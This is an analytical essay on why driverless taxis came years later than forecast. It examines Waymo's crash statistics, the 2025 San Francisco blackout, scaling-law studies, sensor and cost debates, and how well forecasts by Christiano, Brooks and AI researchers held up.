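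They concluded that no developer could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo instead opened its service based on other evidence, and collected most of its driverless miles afterwards. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Waymo published in August 2026, puts the total at over 200 million miles, and Waymo's safety page gives 271.3 million up to the end of June 2026.

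This happens to be almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. Average American drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo acknowledges this on the page and does not publish a separate comparison for deaths. To measure its death rate to within 20%, Waymo would need to drive more than thirty times as far, even if its cars were no safer than human drivers.

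Injury rates can be judged much sooner than death rates because injuries are about 70 times as common. Kalra and Paddock count 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. By the same formulas, a tester needs about 4 million injury-free miles to rule out a higher rate, and about 125 million miles to measure the rate to within 20%. Waymo has driven more than both distances.

Waymo's latest comparison covers five metropolitan areas. Its cars had about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

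Waymo made the comparison itself, but it relied on crash reports that federal regulators require, published the data for others to check, and used peer-reviewed methods. The exact size of the reduction is still open to doubt, partly because Waymo raises the human figure for all injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also often drive without a passenger, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. That probably explains little of the difference, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle depend much less on who is on board, and they also fell by 82%.

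The comparison leaves out freeways, Waymo's cities get almost no snow, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The result is very strong evidence for the fairly specific claim that, within its operating limits on ordinary city streets, Waymo injures far fewer people per mile than the drivers now using those streets. It also makes a high death rate unlikely, since the category with about three crashes covers fatal crashes too.

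### The San Francisco power cut

Crash statistics miss some kinds of trouble. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything adds nothing to the injury count. The most serious example so far came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but sent requests for help faster than staff could respond.

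Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and, when unsure, to ask staff for confirmation. It had set up these checks when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

City supervisors questioned Waymo about the episode at a hearing in March 2026. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the company's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. Just over 800 of its cars had entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped about twice on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken stoppages for cars. Waymo had only about 1,000 robotaxis in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

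People had to retrieve a car at least 63 times. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo's staff of about 70 remote assistants can be ample on most days but too small when many cars need help at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, at random moments, and each answer takes a minute. On average, about 13 assistants are busy at a time, and the chance that all 70 are busy is negligible. If all 800 cars ask within the same minute, the 70 assistants need more than eleven minutes to clear the queue, even if no car asks twice and no other city needs them.

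The long-tail model leaves out this danger because it adds up failures per mile as if each car failed independently. A power cut may be rare for any one car, but it affects hundreds of cars at once. They all run the same software, so they are likely to hesitate in the same way, and they all depend on the same staff for help. Axios reports that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. A car without a signal cannot contact those staff.

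Smith noted in his article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can use what it learns from one bad night to improve its whole fleet, while human drivers each have to learn to handle a dark signal themselves. Waymo responded by sending all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

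But learning to handle blackouts does not necessarily prepare a fleet for the next emergency that affects many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its service in the city in November after a storm, because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were holding up traffic.

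### Foreseeable, for the most part

None of these events was hard to imagine. Independence Day comes on the same date every year, San Francisco has winter storms, and Waymo had written software specifically for dark traffic signals. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout incident was an "operational management failure" and did not seem to have exposed a fault in the cars' software.

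Some situations described as rare are fairly common. Waymo (2023) reported that its cars met an emergency vehicle with its lights or siren on about once every 100 miles, or hundreds of times a day. At that rate, a test fleet that drove a million miles would have had about 10,000 encounters to learn from. If emergency vehicles still caused trouble after that, it was not because engineers had never come across the problem. A car still has to work out what to do in each specific case, such as when a fire engine is reversing towards it across two lanes.

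The long-tail model is therefore too pessimistic in one way and too optimistic in another. It is too pessimistic because it leaves out engineers' ability to anticipate situations. If they could identify the 1,000 most common kinds in the endless list above and prepare the car for them in advance, the remaining kinds would cause one failure per 100,000 miles. The fleet would have to drive about 79 million miles to reach that rate by waiting for each kind to turn up. Making failures ten times rarer would require preparing for ten times as many kinds, which is a lot of work but much less than driving a hundred times as far.

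It is too optimistic because it assumes that one encounter with a kind of situation is enough to fix it for good. A fix may work in one street layout and fail in another, or make the car worse at something else. Waymo's rule about asking for confirmation was a sensible fix, but it failed when the fleet grew too large for it.

Developers could have named many of the rare situations in 2016, but they could not have learned to handle them quickly. The forecasters could have foreseen power cuts, floods and fire engines. Waymo's engineers, at least, did not ignore the problem and had prepared for traffic lights losing power, but they were still caught out when 800 cars met unlit signals on the same day.

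### What more data buys

Newer driving software learns largely from examples, so researchers can measure how much it improves as they add data. Their results, known as scaling laws, partly test the long-tail explanation. If that explanation is right, the software should keep improving, but each improvement should take more data than the last.

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by the company's safety drivers. The models learned to predict how everyone on the road would move next. The researchers then adapted some of them to drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it covered much more or much less distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power law in the computing power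 used for training, toward a minimum that more training would not reduce.

They also found that the best driving model for a given amount of computing is about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so is trained on much more data for its size. They suspect this is partly because a model needs more examples to learn the less common ways of driving, a hypothesis that would fit a long tail well. They also warn that confirming a power law for a related measure of error would take tests over a much wider range of computing power.

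In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a study led from the chip company NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of driving data from 16 hours to 8,192. Their system used camera images to predict the car's path over the next three seconds. Its error fell roughly as the 0.4 power of the data, again towards a floor. The fitted curve implies that, starting from the largest dataset, cutting the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, a 3% cut 29,000 hours, and a 5% cut 273,000. These estimates may be low, because earlier versions of the curve underestimated how much data the system would need.

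A bigger model matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of driving instead of 8,192, so a curve fitted to one model overstates how much data its successors will need.

The system did less well in simulated driving. On two quiet highway routes, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped improving at about one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to a known weakness of learning by imitation. A small mistake takes the car into a position that good drivers never get into, so the training data contains no examples of how to recover. Baniodeh and colleagues found no such plateau, so it may come from how Naumann and colleagues trained or tested their system.

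A third study, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2024)*, used up to four million examples. Error fell as the 0.188 power of the data, so halving the error would take about 40 times as many examples. In simulation, safety scores rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

In the study's most useful experiment, the researchers chose two rare kinds of lane change and merge that the system handled badly, and roughly quadrupled the examples of each while keeping the total amount of data the same. The error in those situations fell by 33% and 23%. According to the study's curve, quadrupling the entire dataset would have cut the average error by about 23%. A few thousand well-chosen examples therefore reduced the error in those situations by as much as millions of ordinary ones would be expected to.

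The researchers also removed two kinds of situation from the training data and tested the system on them. With 50,000 training examples, it did noticeably worse on them than on similar situations it had trained on. With two million, most of the difference disappeared, and the system handled one of the two, steering round an obstacle at high speed, better than some situations it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it had learned about fast driving with what it had learned about obstacles. This is the clearest evidence against the assumption that a self-driving car must be trained on every kind of situation separately.

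All three studies support the main point of the long-tail explanation, that developers get smaller and smaller improvements from adding more of the same. But they mostly measure how closely a car follows a human driver's path, averaged over ordinary traffic. In the NVIDIA data, the car was just keeping to its lane 92% of the time. A system could improve steadily on such a measure and still handle floods badly, so these curves cannot be converted into nines of safety.

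### Does simulation shorten the climb?

Engineers can create rare events in a simulator instead of waiting for them to happen. They can make a car cut across three lanes of a freeway a thousand times in an afternoon, with small changes each time. In terms of the long-tail model, simulation raises the rate at which the software encounters any situation the engineers can describe.

Companies have relied on simulation for a long time. By the end of October 2018, Waymo expected to have driven 7 billion miles in simulation, about 700 times its total on public roads. If a simulated mile taught as much as a real one, 700 times the miles would be worth almost one and a half nines in the model. Waymo still needed two more years to open its driverless service. Perhaps it would have taken much longer without the simulator, but even with 7 billion simulated miles, Waymo still needed real ones.

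Simulators have improved since then. Early tests often replayed recorded traffic, so the other cars didn't respond to the self-driving car. In Waymo's current simulator they do, so a test can show what happens after the car brakes or swerves. Waymo says this lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road. It has now simulated tens of billions of miles.

But a simulator can only reveal problems in the things it simulates. A test of one car at one dark junction would have found nothing wrong before the San Francisco power cut, since Waymo's cars handled thousands of such junctions correctly. To find the problem, engineers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars together with the queue for human help. They could have built such a test only if they had already suspected the queue was a weak point.

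Waymo maintains that there is "no substitute" for miles with nobody at the wheel, because human supervisors and simulators can hide problems. It has an interest in this view, as it has by far the most such miles of any American company. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour its head start over rivals such as Tesla, with which it also disagrees about sensors and software design. Better AI could still provide a faster route, as the experiment with unfamiliar situations suggests. So far, though, Waymo's record supports its view, since it was unprepared for the 2025 blackout even after more than 100 million driverless miles and billions more in simulation.

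## What else slowed driverless cars?

Tesla first gave the public rides with no employee in the car in January 2026, more than five years after Waymo did. The long tail of rare situations cannot explain that gap by itself, because both companies' cars have to handle it. But the companies build their cars differently and have argued for years about whose design is wrong.

### Lidar, maps and the "black box"

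Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses to measure the shape of the car's surroundings. The cameras read signs and traffic lights, while the radar tracks how fast objects are moving and works through rain, fog and dust. The cars also store detailed maps, so their computers can devote more processing to whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Tesla relies on cameras, and a single "end-to-end" neural network turns their images directly into steering and braking.

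Waymo has tried such networks too. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He said that even the best AI models sometimes hallucinate, and that a car on the road cannot start again as a chatbot can. In its ten lessons from 200 million miles, Waymo adds that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Waymo's cars therefore have a separate AI system that checks every path the main software proposes and blocks any that would break a traffic law or risk a collision.

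Waymo has a commercial interest in persuading regulators of this, and its post gives no results for the end-to-end systems it tried. The dispute is also narrower than it sounds, because Waymo has itself replaced many small programs with a few large neural networks. It uses models trained with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI, to interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer's hand signals, though it finds these models too slow to control the car from moment to moment. The main remaining differences are the separate safety check, the maps and the sensors.

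Tesla does not seem to have replied directly, but its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had already said in February that self-driving was "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", because the cameras capture enough information (Finviz). Musk had called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 (Fortune, 2025).

Wayve, a London company that also uses an end-to-end network, does not seem to have replied either, but it has been winning business. It had raised $2.8 billion by July (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). In September, Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's system in production cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026). Wayve's rides with Uber in London began the same month, but with drivers on board (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). Wayve's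 customers evidently trust its technology, but Wayve has not yet shown that it can work without a driver on board.

Electrek (2026) describes Dolgov's examples of what cameras miss. In a dust storm in Phoenix, a Waymo's camera showed almost nothing while its lidar clearly picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. Another Waymo caught a tree branch that its wipers could not clear, and used its other sensors to drive itself back safely. These examples count against the strongest version of Elluswamy's claim, since no AI can extract information that a camera never captured. They do not show how often cameras fail like this, or whether a car with only cameras could simply slow down or stop.

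Crash records would be better evidence, but only Waymo has a long one. An independent study found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). In July Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, 2026). At the study's rate, human drivers would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance and roughly a one in five chance of having none, so even a record with no crashes would have proved little.

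Tesla's total had reached 10 million miles by December. That would be enough for a useful comparison, but in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not tell from the announcement whether the total included supervised driving. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a Tesla critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) argues from federal crash reports that the robotaxis' crashes have been growing faster than their mileage.

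The choice of sensors explains almost none of the industry's delay. Waymo and Cruise both used lidar, and both were late. Sensor choice could explain some of Tesla's extra five years, but probably not all of them, because Google started work on its cars in 2009 and had a long lead.

Tesla has also shown that a company can open a driverless service without lidar, at least in Texas and Florida. In August, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* found no clear evidence that Tesla was about to overtake Waymo. By mid-October, Tesla's driverless cars had covered 558,000 miles in their best week, more than in the whole period up to July. That week they also drove slightly further in Austin than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring, and Musk declared that it "was never a real contest". *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) pointed out that Waymo was still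 driving about seven times as far nationally.

### What a ride costs

A car that can drive itself still has to earn more than it costs, and in 2020 the equipment alone made that difficult. The British motor-trade magazine AM Online reported that year that the hardware added about $200,000 to the cost of each Level 4 or Level 5 car. Volkswagen expected this to fall to $10,000 by 2030.

In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars were giving just over 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 rides per car per day. At that rate, a car that lasts five years will give about 35,000 rides, so $200,000 of equipment would cost almost $6 a ride, and $10,000 would cost about 30 cents. If an average ride takes up half an hour of a driver's time at $20 an hour, doing without the driver saves $10. At 2020 prices, equipment would have used up more than half of that saving.

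Waymo had expected to use its cars much more heavily. In 2018 it estimated that up to 20,000 Jaguars could serve a million trips a day, or 50 trips per car. At 19 trips per car, each trip has to cover more than two and a half times as much of the car's cost.

Sensors have become much cheaper since then. ArenaEV notes that the Chinese carmaker XPeng now fits two lidars to a family car that sells abroad for about $59,000. A robotaxi needs more sensors than that, but their cost is probably no longer the main obstacle.

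Remote assistance also seems fairly cheap. Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time in February, or one for every 43 cars. That comes to 11,760 hours a week, or slightly less than two minutes per ride. At an assumed $40 an hour, it would add about $1.20 to the cost of each ride. The real figure may well be lower, because half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. On these numbers, remote advice alone would not decide whether robotaxis are profitable, although Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide it.

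The need for help shows no sign yet of fading. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, suspects that the industry keeps expecting remote assistants to disappear "any month now". In California, Hubbard found 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, four million miles a week would produce about 20,000 stops, and Waymo's staffing would allow more than half an hour for each. The figures come from different months, and the stops are from California alone, but those differences could hardly explain so much time per stop. Either the staff spend much of their time waiting for a surge in requests, or they do a lot of work that isn't counted as stops.

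Some problems need a person to go to the car. Brooks describes an app called Honk through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. If one ride in a hundred needed such a visit, the visits would add 20 cents to the average cost of a ride. Towing costs more, and Waymo also has to clean and charge its cars.

Empty miles make all of this more expensive. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter. They drove 1.92 miles in total for every mile with a passenger, up from 1.70 the quarter before, so costs that depend on distance, such as electricity and tyres, rose by about 13% per passenger mile. The share of miles with a passenger had earlier climbed from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, and Waymo lost roughly half of that improvement. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between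 fares, but a robotaxi company has to pay for the whole car, while Uber's drivers supply their own cars.

A robotaxi could therefore drive perfectly and still lose money, which is close to the reasoning Ford gave for closing Argo AI. Waymo's slow growth in Phoenix is some evidence that cost slows expansion even where the software works. Waymo opened there in October 2020, and by Bloomberg's estimate it had only about 500 cars in the area almost six years later. It may have preferred to send cars to San Francisco and Los Angeles, and its early software covered only part of the Phoenix area. Still, if each car had been making a good profit, Waymo would have had a strong reason to add thousands more.

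### Permits, trust, the pandemic and capital

Permits have delayed particular companies in particular places. In mid-August 2026 California allowed Waymo to expand into San Diego and Sacramento, and Waymo began opening in San Diego about two weeks later. The permit may have delayed that opening by weeks or months, but there is no sign that it did so by years. California's rules may have delayed Tesla for longer. Most of its robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, where Kothari notes that there are fewer restrictions. In the San Francisco Bay Area, as Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* stresses, Tesla still has an employee in the driver's seat, eleven months after it first operated without one in Austin. California's rules could explain at most those eleven months, and Tesla may have caused some of the delay itself. The rules cannot explain why the first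 services were late, because companies could start in states with lighter rules, as Waymo did in Arizona.

The effect of public distrust is harder to measure. On 27 June 2026 a Waymo collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London. Many people who saw a photograph of the scene online took it as proof that Britain should ban such cars, as O'Malley (2026) described in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*. Reactions like this may make politicians more cautious. But Waymo's passengers take more than 500,000 paid rides a week, so plenty of people are willing to ride, and no figures show that distrust has delayed a service by years.

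The pandemic was at most a minor cause. Ford cited it in 2020 when delaying its launch by a year, from 2021 to 2022. But by then several deadlines had passed and carmakers were already retreating. Daimler's chief executive spoke of a "reality check" in November 2019, according to AM Online. Waymo opened its service to the public during the pandemic.

Investors also withdrew, though mostly because the cars were already late. When GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, Fortune reported that every American carmaker except Tesla had given up on robotaxis. Losing Cruise probably slowed the spread of robotaxis. If Cruise had survived and grown as large as Waymo without taking any of Waymo's passengers, there would now be twice as many rides. Waymo's ridership would take about seven months to double at its pace from May 2024 to April 2026, or about twenty months at California's recent growth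 rate, so a generous estimate of the delay is seven to twenty months. Investment has since started to recover, as Wayve's fundraising shows.

### If the software had been ready in 2020

Even with software that could drive safely anywhere in a large American city, Waymo could not have provided a million rides a day in 2020. At 19 rides per car, it would have needed about 52,500 cars, and it had fewer than 1,000.

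Waymo could probably have raised the money. At $200,000 per car, the equipment would have cost $10.5 billion, about as much as GM spent on Cruise, and investors would have been funding technology that worked. Chrysler and Jaguar had already agreed to supply up to 82,000 vehicles between them. But Waymo would still have had to fit out the cars, open depots and hire staff.

Waymo's fleet recently took about 14 months to double. At that pace, growing from 1,000 cars to 52,500 would take almost seven years. Waymo now plans to grow fivefold in about 14 months, which would shorten the time to a little under three years. Tesla has briefly grown much faster. It had 420 robotaxis on the Texas register in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and 1,958 by 4 December. But Tesla makes its own cars, and registering a car is easier than keeping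 it in use.

The estimates in the last column below are judgments. They overlap, since a company can apply for permits while it builds its fleet, so they should not be added together.

| Cause | Evidence | Likely delay to wide use after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Building and running the fleet | Waymo's actual and planned growth | About three years |
| Permits | Short wait in San Diego, up to eleven months for Tesla in California | Up to a year in some states |
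| Pandemic | Ford's one-year postponement | Up to a year |
| Public distrust | Hostile reactions, but strong demand | A few months |
| Remote staff | About two minutes of work per ride | Very little |
| Lack of capital | Most carmakers left after missing their dates | Very little |

The dispute over sensors is not in the table because ready software would have settled it, but it does affect how long the fleet would take to build. If Tesla's cameras had been enough in 2020, the company could have turned its customers' cars into robotaxis without building a new fleet. It would still have needed permits and, at Waymo's staffing ratio, about 23,000 remote assistants on duty at once for a million cars. The rollout might have taken one or two years instead of three, which helps explain why the design appealed so much to Tesla.

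If the software had been ready, Waymo would have reached a million rides a day by about 2023 or 2024. On its actual path, it will reach that number between 2029 and 2033. The software, including the work of showing that it is safe, therefore accounts for roughly five to ten years of delay, and everything else for about three. Those three years alone would have made any forecast of wide use by 2020 or 2021 wrong, even if the engineers had finished the software in 2020.

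## Whose forecasts held up, and why were others so confident?

Many people who knew the technology did not believe the dates executives were announcing. In early 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered to bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Almost everyone he talked to in technology and academia thought 50% was too high, and three people who worked on self-driving cars thought the idea was crazy. He made about a dozen bets.

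### A bet on ten cities

In April 2016 Christiano put the chance at 60%. At even odds, that gave him an expected profit of only 20 cents per dollar staked, but he was mainly trying to make a point. He thought seven years was a long time and people were too sure a technology's current limitations would last. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast.

His estimate fell to between 50% and 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% in 2018. When the deadline came, Phoenix was the only city with a service that arguably met the terms, so he lost. Some of the bets were stricter and required the services to cover more than half of the commutes in a city, but they were all similar, so losing a dozen of them was little more than one mistake.

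Christiano saw signs of wild optimism mainly in company valuations, vague headlines and Musk's statements, and hardly at all among the experts he met. His sample was informal, and an offer to bet attracts people who disagree. Some people in the field were also hopeful, including Karpathy after his perfect ride in 2014. Still, ten cities by 2023 was a modest target in a year when Lyft's co-founder expected self-driving cars to provide most of the company's rides by 2021. Engineers who thought the ten-city target was crazy can hardly have believed Lyft's forecast.

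In 2023, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%. He had underestimated the gap between a system that works fairly well and one that works well enough to use, and had given too little weight to the experts, who knew about obstacles that were hard to put into words. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. In his view, the technology and the rules were mature enough by then that the date of the tenth city depended heavily on chance events such as the pandemic.

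The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, makes this claim easier to check. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. If the true chance was q, a forecaster should expect a score of

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If the true chance, q, was 35%, the middle of Christiano's range, then forecasts of 60% and 10% are each off by 25 percentage points and each add a penalty of 0.0625, so his claim is exactly right. But if q was 20%, the 60% forecast adds 0.16 and the 10% forecast adds only 0.01.

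Later events suggest that the probability was below 35%. The first public driverless service opened four and a half years after April 2016, which left less than three years to open in nine more cities. Waymo took more than five years to do that. One outcome isn't enough to establish what the odds were, but 10% looks more defensible now than Christiano thought in 2023.

### When did the tenth city open?

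Christiano also made a new forecast in July 2023. He thought the public would probably be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest American cities in two and a half years, or about January 2026. He had first written two years but changed it within a minute, and he cited the change as a sign of how unstable the estimate was.

The Associated Press (2026) reported that Waymo expanded to Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on 24 February 2026, bringing its total to ten metropolitan areas. But in the new cities Waymo was still choosing its passengers from people who had downloaded its app, according to its *Ready to Ride* (2026). In 2023 Christiano did not yet count San Francisco, where people had to join a waiting list. By the same rule, a new city should count only once anyone can download the app and get a driverless ride.

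By that rule, the tenth metropolitan area was Houston, which Waymo opened to everyone on 20 August 2026. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta already had open services. Miami and Orlando followed in April, as Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) announced, then Nashville in June and Dallas in early August. This count leaves out Tesla and Zoox, which covered only small parts of several of their cities. Including them could move the date to the spring.

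Orlando is not one of the fifty largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo serves it as part of the Bay Area. If San Jose is not counted separately from San Francisco, Waymo reached the tenth city on 14 October, when it opened service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone. A strict scorer might also object to counting Austin and Atlanta because, as Brooks notes, people there book through Uber and may get a human driver. Excluding those two also puts the tenth city in October.

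Christiano's estimate was therefore about seven months too early, or one to nine months too early under the other rules for counting Waymo's cities. That is a good result, especially since Cruise, then the leading American company, stopped its driverless service three months after his forecast. He also estimated that services able to handle more than half of the commutes in each city would take three and a half years, until about January 2027. That date has not arrived, and nobody publishes the figures needed to check the estimate.

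### Brooks's predictions

Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every New Year since. He plans to continue until 2050. In most of the predictions, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can only be wrong if it happens before that year.

One of Brooks's predictions addresses nearly the same question as Christiano's bet. He predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach ten major American cities before 2025. He meant services using cars that people would also drive themselves at other times, and no company runs a service like that. Even without this condition, his prediction was right, though by less than two years. When he made the prediction, executives were still promising robotaxis for 2019 to 2021.

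He did much worse with his prediction that no major city would have an unrestricted driverless taxi service before 2032. He accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looked like one "8 years earlier than I predicted", but doesn't fully count it because it uses remote help and has limited drop-off points.

His experience illustrates both complaints. In November 2025 an empty Waymo came down the steep street outside his house while a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet. He walked towards the car to keep it from squeezing past. It tried three times before it turned around, and he suspects a remote worker finally told it where to go. He also took about two dozen Waymo rides that year, and the car rarely dropped him right at his door.

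The complaint about drop-offs has some merit, because his prediction specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. The complaint about human help is weaker, since SAE does not count remote advice as driving. Marking this prediction as wrong by eight years is fairer than leaving it undecided.

Brooks judges his prediction about electric cars more strictly. He predicted that they would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share was 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when buyers were rushing to claim a tax credit before it ended, and he calls himself "way too optimistic". As worded, though, the prediction would still be right if they reached 30% in 2040. He evidently thought of his dates as rough estimates of when things would happen, and by that standard the taxi prediction looks even worse.

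Another prediction, that driverless taxis would not be in 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028, will probably hold, since Waymo was in only 15 metropolitan areas in October 2026. But it may also prove optimistic, in the same sense as the one about electric cars, if the fiftieth city comes long after 2028. Brooks concludes that he was "a little too optimistic" across all his subjects, which include space travel, though his one large error on driverless taxis was to be too pessimistic.

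He has since made a smaller error of the same kind. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla was carrying passengers in it later that year, though only in Austin and Dallas.

Comparing these forecasts with Christiano's requires probabilities, which neither Brooks nor the companies gave. The table below uses assumed probabilities: 5% that an event would happen before a "no earlier than" date, 5% for anything an engineer called crazy, and 90% that a company would meet a date it announced.

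| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2016: ten cities by July 2023 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Sceptical engineers, 2016: the same event | 5% (assumed) | No | 0.0025 |
| Brooks, 2018: ten cities before 2025 | 5% (assumed) | No | 0.0025 |
| Brooks, 2018: unrestricted taxi service before 2032 | 5% (assumed) | Yes | 0.90 |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis at scale in 2019 | 90% (assumed) | No | 0.81 |

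Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Brooks's error about the unrestricted taxi worsened his score slightly more than GM's broken promise worsened GM's, because he was just as confident in the opposite direction. The engineers did best, but only on one question. Nobody recorded what they expected after 2023, and some of them might have made Brooks's mistake if Christiano had asked about 2032.

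### What AI researchers expected of trucks

Christiano relied on conversations, but a proper survey took place within weeks of his forecast. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected answers in May and June 2016 from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those they contacted. They asked when it would become feasible to fully automate several jobs, including truck driving. A job counted as fully automatable once someone could build machines that did it better and more cheaply than people.

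The combined forecast gave automated truck driving a 50% chance by 2027, six years after the date Ford announced that August for its robotaxis and eight years after GM's. The gap is larger than it looks, because the researchers were estimating when automated trucks would be possible, which should come before companies put them into service.

Researchers who had studied in North America and those who had studied in Asia gave dates for self-driving trucks that were less than six months apart, but their dates for automated shop assistants differed by about ten years. Perhaps they agreed about trucks because they had all been following the same news about self-driving cars.

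The researchers' forecast was for 2027, but driverless trucks already exist. Aurora, a company run by Chris Urmson, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody driving. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Driving a few motorway routes does not show that a machine can do a truck driver's whole job more cheaply than a person, so the researchers may still prove too optimistic. Even so, they were much less wrong than the executives, whose predicted dates passed years ago.

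The exact year deserves little weight, though, because the answers in this survey depended heavily on wording. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about every occupation instead, which means nearly the same thing, the figure was 122 years.

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues checked the 2016 group's forecasts of more specific achievements, such as winning at poker or folding laundry. The forecasts implied that about four would happen by the start of 2022, and two did. A new group they surveyed in 2019 expected 1.65 on average, and one happened.

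Both groups expected more milestones than were reached, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test was weak, because any number of milestones from one to seven would have been consistent with the 2016 forecasts. The 2016 survey had also asked when a leading laboratory could reach each milestone within a year if it chose to, so some may have been possible even though no one had tried. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked instead when someone would reach each milestone and make it public.

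The two achievements that did happen came sooner than the 2016 group had expected. An AI beat leading poker players in 2019, about two years before the date by which the group had given it even odds. Another passed the human benchmark on Atari video games in 2020, more than thirteen years early. The researchers made large errors in both directions, so the survey does not support the idea that AI experts are always too optimistic.

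### What a bold date could buy

Executives had reasons to sound surer than the engineers Christiano met. Robotaxi companies need a lot of money before they earn any, and one that looks slow may not get it. Brooks thinks that if Waymo or Zoox failed, or even just stopped growing fast, other companies would find it nearly impossible to raise enough. In 2016 no company had a driverless service to show investors, so a launch date was one of the few things companies could offer them. A company that said 2030 while its rivals said 2020 also risked losing engineers to them.

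Tesla also had customers to persuade. According to Brooks, many paid in advance for its self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as robotaxis when they weren't using them.

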